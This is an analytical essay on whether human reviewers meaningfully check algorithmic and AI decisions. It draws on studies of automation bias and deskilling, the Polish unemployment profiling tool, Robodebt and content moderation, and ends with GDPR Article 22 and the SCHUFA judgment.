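People can be averse to a system and still pass on its bias, because even a small influence on individual choices can add up to discrimination across many. Suppose an employer compares 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, and would choose men and women equally often without advice. If a system always recommends the man and raises the share of men chosen from 50 to 55 per cent, 50 women lose a job they would otherwise have got. Someone observing a single recruiter would still see them disagree with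 the system nearly half the time.

The participants' stated preferences for men or women, and for Germans or Italians, affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. The participants therefore did not filter out the generic system's bias, and they added some of their own to the fair system's recommendations.

These participants had reasons for caution that a bank employee might not have. They made twelve choices without feedback, and the software was predicting unfamiliar things. For the human resources staff, it predicted how many sums a stranger would get right, and for the bankers, how much money a stranger would pay back in a game. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, people complained that without feedback they could not judge their own performance or the AI's. A loan officer who sees borrowers repay or default over several years can form a better-founded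 opinion of the software, and might trust it more or less as a result.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments with civil servants and members of the public in the Netherlands. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice attributed to an algorithm than the same advice attributed to a human expert. The researchers also looked for "selective adherence", which means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes about a group of people, and found it among members of the public but not among civil servants. The civil servants may have been unusually alert to the danger because they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had wrongly pursued families with the help of a discriminatory algorithm.

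This is good evidence against the idea that officials defer to machines because they are machines. It is weaker evidence against over-reliance, because people may also follow a human expert who is wrong. If an officer stops a claimant's payments after a bad recommendation, the claimant is harmed just as much even if the officer would have deferred equally to a colleague.

The experiments do not support a general rule that professionals trust AI too much. The radiologists followed wrong advice most of the time, the psychiatrists did so occasionally, and the recruiters and bankers paid little attention to advice, good or bad. The radiologists had first seen the system succeed, and they were judging images, where a second opinion is hard to refute. The other groups either had no track record to judge the system by or felt able to judge the task for themselves. Reviewers in a benefits office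 are probably closer to the radiologists in their experience of the system, since they see it get things right every day.

### What an afternoon's experiment cannot measure

None of this settles whether reliance grows over time. It might grow as early caution wears off, and if ten correct suggestions can mislead a radiologist, a thousand might do so more thoroughly. But early enthusiasm can wear off too, and people who use a system for months may discover where it fails. A recruiter may find, for instance, that it misreads foreign qualifications, and check those applications more closely than at the start.

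Short experiments also distort the conditions of daily work. About a third of the suggestions were wrong in the main part of the mammography experiment and in the antidepressant one, far more than most organisations would tolerate. Frequent errors should keep people alert, so these experiments may understate over-reliance when errors are rare. But participants choosing drugs for imaginary patients have less reason to be careful than a doctor treating a real one, so the same experiments may overstate the problem. An hour is also too short for participants to lose a skill through disuse or pick up a colleague's habit of approving everything.

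Records from real workplaces cover longer periods, but they usually contain only the share of outputs that people approved. Write *e* for the share of outputs that are wrong, *g* for the share of correct outputs that the reviewer approves and *w* for the share of wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then

(1 − *e*) × *g* + *e* × *w*.

Growing reliance means a rise in *w*, the share of wrong outputs that staff approve. If the system is wrong once in a hundred cases and *w* rises from 20 to 90 per cent, checking has declined sharply, but the overall approval rate rises by only 0.7 percentage points. A small improvement in the software, or a few weeks of easier cases, would have the same effect. To measure *w* directly, researchers have to know which outputs were wrong, for example because they planted the errors themselves.

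Anthropic's experiment met that condition and provides the most direct evidence of growing reliance, although over hours rather than months. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. If individuals did change, they changed quickly. Over-reliance at the start was a larger problem than the later drop in refusals, since about 83 per cent of testers let the command through even early in a session.

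### Coding agents and the meaning of fewer approvals

In February 2026, Anthropic also published figures on how people use Claude Code in their own work, which The Decoder, an AI news site, summarised. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. One would expect this pattern if trust grows with use, and Anthropic partly interprets it that way.

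But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic suggests that users change how they supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The benefits officer would be making a similar change if they stopped signing off individual flags and started calling back doubtful cases. They would then look careless if only sign-offs were counted, but more careful if call-backs were counted.

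Whether the new method is as safe depends on whether users interrupt at the right moments, which can't be judged from the number of interruptions. If users interrupt more often, they might be catching more mistakes, or they might be giving the agent harder tasks on which it makes more mistakes. A user who is watching can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but some mistakes, such as deleting a database, can happen too quickly to interrupt.

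There are also more mundane explanations for the rise in automatic approval. Claude Code originally required manual approval unless users changed the settings. Anthropic notes, in an account reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the shift may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had. People who dislike the agent stop using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group consists of those who got on well with it. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so even the heaviest users had only about five months' experience.

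According to Anthropic, users were approving 97 per cent of individual permission requests by the summer of 2026. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of over-entrustment. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent put to them for approval, so they were still exercising judgement. They seem to have used it mainly to decide what the agent should do, and had little attention left for the commands that followed, even though a rare one might be dangerous.

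### A year in a radiotherapy department

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed source on changes in a profession that makes decisions about people. The study followed the first twelve months of an AI planning tool in a five-site North American hospital system. The tool drafts radiation plans, which have to deliver enough dose to the tumour while sparing the surrounding organs, and staff review and adjust the drafts. Forty-two people took part, including 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists and 7 dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and 5 workshops, and sat with staff for 52 sessions in which the staff thought aloud as they worked.

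By the hospital's own measures, the tool made planning 15 per cent faster and the plans slightly better. The researchers also noticed smaller changes in how people worked. One dosimetrist who used to prepare three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. A physicist said the suggestions had all begun to look right, "even when they're not perfect". A senior oncologist said that "my intuition is rusting" and that it was now less common to sense at once when something was off in a complex plan.

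After about six months the complaints became more specific. By the ninth month at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to build a plan without the AI during a workshop, they succeeded but took longer than they once had. Other staff took precautions, such as one who made one plan a week without the tool and a physicist who had the team bet coffees on its output before they ran it.

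This account fits growing reliance well, and it comes from people doing their real jobs. It does not show that they accepted more wrong plans, because the researchers did not count errors, and plan quality stayed within acceptable limits in the early months. Trying two plans instead of the previous four may be a sensible response to a good first draft. The study had no comparison group without the AI, and staff who attend workshops about their relationship with AI may become more likely to blame it for ordinary rustiness. Partway through, to discourage over-reliance, the researchers also added a feature that showed who had changed a plan and why, so the later months do not show what would have happened without that feature.

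Staff relied on the tool in routine cases but became more careful in rare or complicated ones. One oncologist described ignoring its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Experienced staff seemed to know when to be suspicious of the tool. The researchers were more worried about junior colleagues, who sometimes felt safe with it in difficult cases too.

### Does skill fade when the AI is switched off?

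Apart from trust, the dosimetrists' remarks raise the question of whether reviewers lose skill, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. The best data on whether AI causes this loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen in real time.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per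 cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A drop of that size within three months is surprising among doctors with an average of 27 years' experience, and lost skill alone may not explain it. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations at the centres rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have spent less time inspecting each bowel, but the researchers had no data on inspection time. The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, though the decline remained after adjusting for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against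 concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had it. Perhaps their skill fell and the tool made up for only half of the loss, but a change in the patients or in the pace of work would also have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

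*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a study whose measurements were planned in advance. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics carried out 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a somewhat different measure from the one used in the Polish study.

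| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a Japanese team, Okumura and colleagues, who found that detection without AI held steady over three years at a hospital that had adopted AI. However, the doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

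The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right, because the studies measured doctors at different moments. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear once the AI is removed. If so, the Polish doctors had lost a habit of looking carefully more than an ability to recognise what they saw. The Norwegian study also does not rule out a real loss. For experienced doctors, its data are compatible with results from roughly 23 to 31 per cent after removal, and the lower end would be nearly as bad as the Polish decline. These doctors had gained nothing from the tool, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If they paid it little attention, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

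The one direct comparison found better results among doctors who had trained with AI, although trainees might be expected to suffer most because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors. Six is a very small number, but the result has a plausible explanation. The tool marks a spot on an image that the trainee is already examining, so each mark on a polyp they had overlooked shows them what they missed. A new benefits officer who sees a fraud flag but never opens the file doesn't get this feedback.

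## How do workload, targets and blame discourage staff from overruling the system?

A reviewer can notice that an output looks wrong and still approve it. Suppose the benefits officer finds a payslip that does not fit the fraud flag and thinks the software has probably made a mistake. Approving the flag takes one click, and nobody will ask why. To reject it, the officer has to ring the employer and sign a written reason, and will have to explain the decision if the claimant turns out to have been cheating. Even an attentive officer who does not trust the software at all may therefore approve the flag, because approval means less work and less risk of blame, though it may harm the claimant.

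| Cost to the officer | Approving the flag | Overruling it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A few seconds | Perhaps 20 minutes, with a phone call |
| Reasons | None | A written justification that a supervisor can read |
| If the software was right | Nothing to answer for | A recorded decision that let a fraud continue |
| If the software was wrong | Usually nothing, unless the claimant appeals and wins | Usually nothing, but little credit either |

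If the officer rejects ten flags in a day at 20 minutes each, that takes 200 of the day's 450 minutes. The other 90 flags then get less than three minutes each instead of four and a half, so correcting some mistakes makes the officer more likely to miss others. Barot reports that people with very little time to decide stay close to the algorithm's suggestion to save mental effort. The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. In an EDPS example, a reviewer looking at a photograph of a driver can confirm at a glance that someone is driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. Deciding whether a mismatch in the records amounts to fraud also takes that kind of judgement.

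Staff find it hard to write down a reason for overruling the system when their doubt comes from experience. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes an assessor who interviews a job applicant and concludes that the person lacks leadership qualities. The assessor then starts to doubt this because an algorithm has rated the applicant a 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. A score of 9 is easier to defend in a meeting than an impression, even though the interview may well be the better evidence.

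The EDPS points out that reviewers may also fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Barot suggests that this fear favours approval because, if people regard a decision as the algorithm's, reviewers carry little of the responsibility for going along with it but take on much more if they depart from it.

### Correcting a profile in a Polish job centre

Poland's public employment service is the best-documented example of these pressures. From 2014 to 2019, its job centres used a profiling tool that placed every registered unemployed person in one of three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, describe a simple points system with no machine learning. Each answer to 24 questions scored between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total supposedly meant the person was harder to employ. More than 22 points put someone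 in the second profile, and more than 59 in the third. Women received one point for their sex, and anyone who expected the job centre to find them work received seven.

People in the second profile could get the widest range of training, subsidies and work placements. Those in the third, about a third of the unemployed, could get almost no help finding work, although they kept free health insurance without having to look for a job. Nobody could appeal against their profile.

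Formally, the job centre's counsellor made the final decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the software took eight answers from existing records, and the counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview. The software then proposed a profile, which the counsellor could change. Counsellors who changed it had to type in a justification, and the ministry could see the change. A warning highlighted in green reminded them that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system".

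The ministry's training manual confirmed that counsellors could change a profile, but the reason the researchers quote from it is a mismatch between an unemployed person's attitude and their answers. The manual also portrayed unemployed people as likely to abuse the system, so this permission was more useful to a counsellor who suspected a client of lying than to one who suspected that the tool was wrong.

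According to an early ministry figure, counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had used the option at least once, so they knew how to make a correction and had at some point thought it worth the trouble. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor had profiled that many people once, they would have made between one and two corrections each on average. The same researchers later gave a higher but still low figure of below 4 per cent.

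Counsellors had little time, which helps to explain this. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. Even a five-minute justification would have taken about as long as a whole interview.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, reports that counsellors mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a correction. According to the EDPS, local managers in some places discouraged or prohibited corrections because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

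Moving someone out of the third profile could also create work, because counsellors saw people in that profile as rarely as twice a year and people in the second up to once a week. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that a big advantage of third-profile clients was that "I don't have to take care of them", which left more time for people the counsellor could help. Job centres with better results also received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses. This rewarded them for concentrating on people likely to find work anyway.

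Counsellors went along with the tool more than 99 times in 100, but they probably did not agree with it that often, and growing trust is a poor explanation because they disliked it. In a government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The first figure does not prove that they thought the profiles wrong, since a tool can also be useless because it only confirms what staff already know. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found counsellors critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and attribute this partly to policy and organisational factors. *How Context Matters*, a later article on the same case, argues that earlier research neglected such factors and concentrated on the cognitive limits behind over-reliance.

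Counsellors rarely corrected the software's result, but they could also influence it by choosing which answers to tick, so the low correction rate does not show that the software made all the decisions. The list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whom employers rejected for lacking an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" where the problem was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

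These workarounds left no written reason for the decision. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and the ministry could not learn from those answers that its questionnaire lacked an option for homelessness. Recording open corrections may therefore have encouraged counsellors to use their judgement where nobody could examine it, although they would have had to interpret the ambiguous questionnaire to some extent even without the warning.

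The ministry had a reasonable case for requiring counsellors to record a written reason for each correction. Under the previous system, critics had accused job centres of making arbitrary decisions and favouring people who were easy to place, and a written reason makes favouritism harder. But counsellors did not have to explain why they accepted a profile, even an absurd one, so the requirement also discouraged justified corrections.

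Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that excluding the third group was discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have set out what data the tool could use. The government abandoned profiling the following year.

### Robodebt and the removal of the reviewers

Targets that count finished cases discourage overruling, because an officer can approve dozens of flags in the time it takes to reject one. Employers can also set targets for the outcome. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a firm that assesses claims for insurers and tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. These assessors may overrule the algorithm freely when it proposes to pay a claim, but not when it proposes to refuse one. Staff may favour their employer even without such an instruction. The EDPS notes that employees in the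 Joint Research Centre's study tended to put the company's interests before fairness, even when those interests were only implicit.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, aimed to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The government had mostly removed human reviewers from the process, so the scheme is a weak example of targets overwhelming them. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits only during the other six, averaging would assign them A$500 every fortnight of the year, and they would appear to have hidden income while on benefits.

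The EDPS presents Robodebt as a failure of reviewers' intentions. It says employees were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The public inquiry reached a different conclusion in its July 2023 report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the inquiry found the department had fully automated existing procedures and removed people from them so that it could raise as many debts in a week as it had usually raised in a year.

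By late 2016, Robodebt was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. With the same staff as before, each case could have had only 1/52 of the earlier time, so a review that used to take a full working day would have had to fit into less than nine minutes. The royal commission also described the automation as extremely rigid. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes its description of a set of business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". An officer with doubts would have had little opportunity to act on them.

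The commission's account deserves more weight on this point because it investigated the scheme, whereas the EDPS relied on a teaching case in an academic journal. Both accounts could still be partly right, since the scheme changed over the years and staff who handled the remaining manual steps may well have worked under targets. But Robodebt is weak evidence of how targets affect a reviewer who has a real choice, and better evidence of what managers may do when they want more decisions than reviewers can examine.

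The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. The inquiry also heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Doubts at a much more senior level than a case officer's therefore had little effect. The government continued the scheme despite heavy public criticism until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging.

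### Seconds per item in content moderation

Content moderators can overrule the system, but they have very little time to decide. On large social media platforms, an automated system flags potentially harmful posts and a person, often employed by a subcontractor, assesses them. The EDPS describes moderators who have only seconds for each item and view graphic violence and child abuse, often without counselling or other mental health support. At a hypothetical ten seconds per item, a moderator would see 2,700 items in a seven-and-a-half-hour day.

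The time limit and the distressing material make each other worse. Suppose the system flags a video of a beating, which could be a militia's propaganda or a witness's evidence of a crime. To find out, the moderator has to watch more of it, probably with the sound on, and read the poster's text. Checking properly takes time, as it does for a benefits officer reviewing a file, but it also exposes the moderator to more of the beating. Agreeing with the flag removes the post and lets the moderator stop watching.

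Desensitisation makes the material easier to look at, and for moderators it may be partly a way of coping. A moderator who no longer reacts strongly could in principle examine a video more calmly, but may also lose a sense of how harmful it would be to other people. One who still reacts strongly may remove anything unpleasant without considering its purpose. Those removals would look like agreement with the system, although they have nothing to do with trusting it.

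The EDPS concludes that poor working conditions harm both the moderators and the quality of their decisions. This is plausible, but its account includes no error rates and no comparison with moderators who have more time or better support, so it cannot show how much of the problem comes from the pace of work and how much from the material they review.

### Does blame make reviewers careful?

Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the people closest to a system often take the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, they absorb blame that would otherwise damage the technology's reputation, which is protected "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as the EDPS quotes Elish. If the benefits software wrongly stops a family's payments and a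 newspaper takes up the case, the authority can point out that an officer approved the decision, even if the officer had only four and a half minutes and out-of-date tax data to work with.

The EDPS compares this to the label "pilot error", which can hide poor training, badly designed controls or pressure from the airline. But the nearest person is sometimes at fault too, even when the company has also failed. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that this distraction had prevented the driver from reacting in time, and criticised Uber for not doing enough to keep its drivers watching the road.

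The moral crumple zone might make reviewers more willing to overrule the system, because people who take the blame for its mistakes have a good reason to catch them. Psychologists have tested the same argument for personal accountability in experiments, on the reasoning that someone who will have to explain a decision has a reason to read the file first. The EDPS wants workplaces to emphasise accountability, but it warns against making scapegoats of operators.

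Whether blame has this effect depends on which mistakes attract it. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the chance that a flag is wrong, and *t* the extra effort of overruling it. Let *A* be the blame the officer would expect for approving a wrong flag, and *R* the blame for rejecting a correct one, both adjusted for the chance that anybody finds out. An officer who considered only these personal costs would overrule the flag when

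*p* × *A* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *R*,

which means when *p* is greater than (*t* + *R*) / (*A* + *R*).

Suppose that overruling takes 10 minutes of extra effort and that blame is measured in minutes of equivalent trouble. If wrong approvals seldom come to light, the blame for them (*A*) might be 10 and the blame for wrong rejections (*R*) 20. The officer would then gain nothing by overruling, even when certain that the flag was wrong. If *A* and *R* were both 20, the officer would overrule when more than 75 per cent sure. If both were 100, the threshold would fall to 55 per cent, because the effort of overruling would matter much less relative to the blame. Stronger accountability therefore helps in this example, as long as it applies equally to both mistakes. If only *R* increased from 20 to 100, the threshold would rise from 75 to about 92 per cent.

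Most officers also care about the claimant, so they are more willing to overrule the system than you would expect from these figures. Arguably they should be even more willing, because wrongly stopping a family's income usually does more harm than paying a dishonest claimant for another month.

Blame for a wrong approval is also often a poor incentive because it comes late and depends on luck. A scandal may break two years later, with the blame falling on whichever officer signed the case, while a supervisor can question a rejection the same week. Officers who expect to be blamed however carefully they read a file have little reason to read it. Holding them accountable for things they control, such as opening the payslips and recording what they showed, avoids this problem. But it doesn't give them more time to read, and an officer with only 20 seconds per file may write more convincing excuses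 instead of checking more carefully.

Staff using the Polish system had to give reasons only when they made a correction, which is the one-sided arrangement identified as a risk in the calculation. This requirement may explain the low correction rate, but heavy caseloads, managers' instructions and the hidden workarounds would also have lowered it, and no one has separated their effects.

Blame also affects the organisation's incentives. If a wrongful debt ends with a reprimand for the officer who approved it, the authority has less reason to find out why the software raised it or why nobody had time to check. When a controller misses a critical alert, for example, the EDPS recommends that investigators ask why the system allowed so many alerts to build up and why the procedures gave so little help in responding to them, rather than why the controller did not stop the failure.

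## When does routine approval stop counting as human intervention in law?

The benefits officer who approves 98 of every 100 flags, most of them unread, still signs every decision. If that signature makes the decision human, Europe's strict rule on automated decisions does not apply to the benefits authority. Otherwise, software has been stopping people's payments, and the authority may have broken the law thousands of times in six months. Courts and regulators agree that a signature alone is not enough, but they have said much less about how much examination is enough.

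### The rule and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Stopping a family's benefit payments plainly has a legal effect, so the dispute in the benefits office would be about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

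Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a ban that applies whether or not the person objects. The court took this position in its first judgment on the article, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit information company involved.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision fully if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A bank can try to rely on the contract. A benefits authority will usually need a statute, because it has no contract with claimants, and people who live on the payments can hardly refuse consent freely. Where a decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial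 public interest. (The GDPR does not cover police work on crime, for which a separate EU directive has a similar rule.)

A person can intervene before or after the decision. If an officer genuinely examines a flag before the payments stop, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply. If the authority relies on an exception to automate the decision, the claimant can afterwards request human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The GDPR sets out these rights for the contract and consent exceptions, and the CJEU held that a national law authorising automation must provide them too.

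A token check therefore leaves the flag unexamined before the decision and lets the authority refuse the claimant's Article 22 rights afterwards, on the ground that an officer made the decision. The claimant may still have an ordinary appeal under benefits law, but a rejected job applicant often has nothing comparable.

Someone who reviews cases only on request has an easier task than the officer with the daily queue. Suppose five of the ten wrongly flagged people complain, along with ten of the ninety rightly flagged. A third of the complaints then involve a wrong flag, although only a tenth of all flags are wrong, and the people complaining usually bring the missing payslip. If the laboratory findings about rare targets carry over, this reviewer will also be better at spotting errors. But review on request does not help the five wrongly flagged people who did not complain, so it cannot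 replace a check on every case.

### Authority, competence and all the relevant data

The usual test for a genuine check comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Their successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines in May 2018. The authorities want meaningful oversight, which they say requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. They add that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

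The benefits officer has the authority, since the reject button works. The officer's competence may have faded after months without reading files, but the officer can probably still understand a payslip. However, an officer who sees only the word "fraud" and a score has not considered data such as the claimant's income, so most of the approvals in the sixth month would fail this test.

An inspector can check a reviewer's authority and competence from a job description and a training record, because neither changes from case to case. Whether the reviewer considered the data can differ with each case. An organisation's paperwork can therefore be in perfect order even though its reviewers no longer check the decisions they approve.

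"All the relevant data" also needs a sensible limit. Nobody can read ten years of a claimant's records in four and a half minutes, and most of those records have no bearing on a mismatch in March. A workable reading would require the reviewer to look at the facts that could change the outcome, including any that the software did not have. This would be demanding for a bank employee who sees the same 200 variables that the credit model uses. The employee has formally considered everything, but can add little to the calculation without contacting the applicant.

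The guidelines are influential but do not bind courts. They were written for a simple arrangement in which one organisation runs the system and employs the reviewer, but the CJEU considered a more complicated arrangement.

### How a credit score became a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. When OQ asked what information it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She then went to the administrative court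 in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The court went through the conditions of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. It accepted that the processing was "solely automated", since everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the question put to the court described it as automated. For the effect on the person, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a customer with too low a score would be refused a bank loan "in almost all cases", which meant that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing it is already an automated decision.

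The court's other reason was that a narrower reading would have left a gap. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to explain the score to the applicant, but generally could not because it lacked the information. The court saw a risk that organisations would get round Article 22 by dividing the work in this way.

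SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German statute that might have authorised it, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left that question to the German judges, but told them that any such law must also respect the GDPR's general principles.

The phrase "draws strongly" came from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the CJEU neither defined it nor set a percentage for it. As a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, whether the score counted as a decision depended on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. The same score could therefore be an automated decision at a bank that follows it almost blindly, but only advice at one that regularly departs from it.

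### Can habitual deference alone turn support into a decision?

The judges did not ask whether bank employees read the applications, how long they took, or whether they had the power to approve a loan despite a low score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling as applying even when people are involved, provided they follow the score in almost all cases. Laux and Ruschemeier go a little further, arguing that a decision can fall under Article 22 even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise, because the court considered the whole process of granting a loan, not only who was formally responsible.

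On a narrower reading, SCHUFA is a rule for companies that sell scores to others, and a single organisation with its own reviewers still has to satisfy only the guidelines. In the benefits office, the same authority runs the software and makes the decision, so it could explain the flags to claimants, and the gap that troubled the court would not arise.

A case about Austria's public employment service makes the narrower reading harder to defend. The service had developed software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and classed them as high, medium or low, which would affect the support each person received. Austria's data protection authority prohibited it in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, accepting that counsellors had the final say and that the service had instructed them not to adopt the results uncritically. On 21 December 2023,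 two weeks after SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. It held that the calculated chances could themselves amount to an automated decision if they largely determined how the service treated a jobseeker. The service was scoring people for its own use, so the court applied the SCHUFA test within a single organisation.

That test also makes instructions less useful as evidence. Telling counsellors not to follow the software blindly shows how the employer wants them to work, but a court deciding whether the score plays a determining role needs to know what they do in practice. Poland's counsellors could change a profile but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, so they would have had difficulty convincing such a court that the score did not play a determining role.

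However, a high rate of agreement cannot be the whole test either. Consider two benefits offices that each approve 98 flags in 100.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags in 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Files the officers read | All | Almost none |
| Flags approved | 98 | 98 |
| Wrong flags approved | 0 | At least 8 |

In both offices a flag leads to the loss of payments in almost all cases, which matches the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders acted on scores. But the officers in Office A have examined every case and changed the result wherever it needed changing. It would be odd to say they had decided nothing, and odder still if their decisions became more "automated" whenever the software improved and left them less to correct. A court could still distinguish the two offices under the words "draws strongly", because the officers in Office A draw mainly on the files and happen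 to agree with the software.

An example from medicine also suggests that the rate of agreement alone does not show whether a person is making the decision. A doctor who nearly always prescribes an antibiotic when a laboratory machine reports a bacterial infection depends heavily on the machine. Few people would say the machine made the decision, because the doctor would notice a result that did not fit the patient.

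Habitual deference probably turns support into a decision when staff approve without looking at anything that could lead to a different answer. The guidelines describe that case almost exactly, and the reasoning in SCHUFA about getting round Article 22 also fits it. A high approval rate is a reason to suspect such a habit but cannot prove it. The benefits officer's daily approvals rose only from about 90 to 98, even though the officer had almost stopped reading files.

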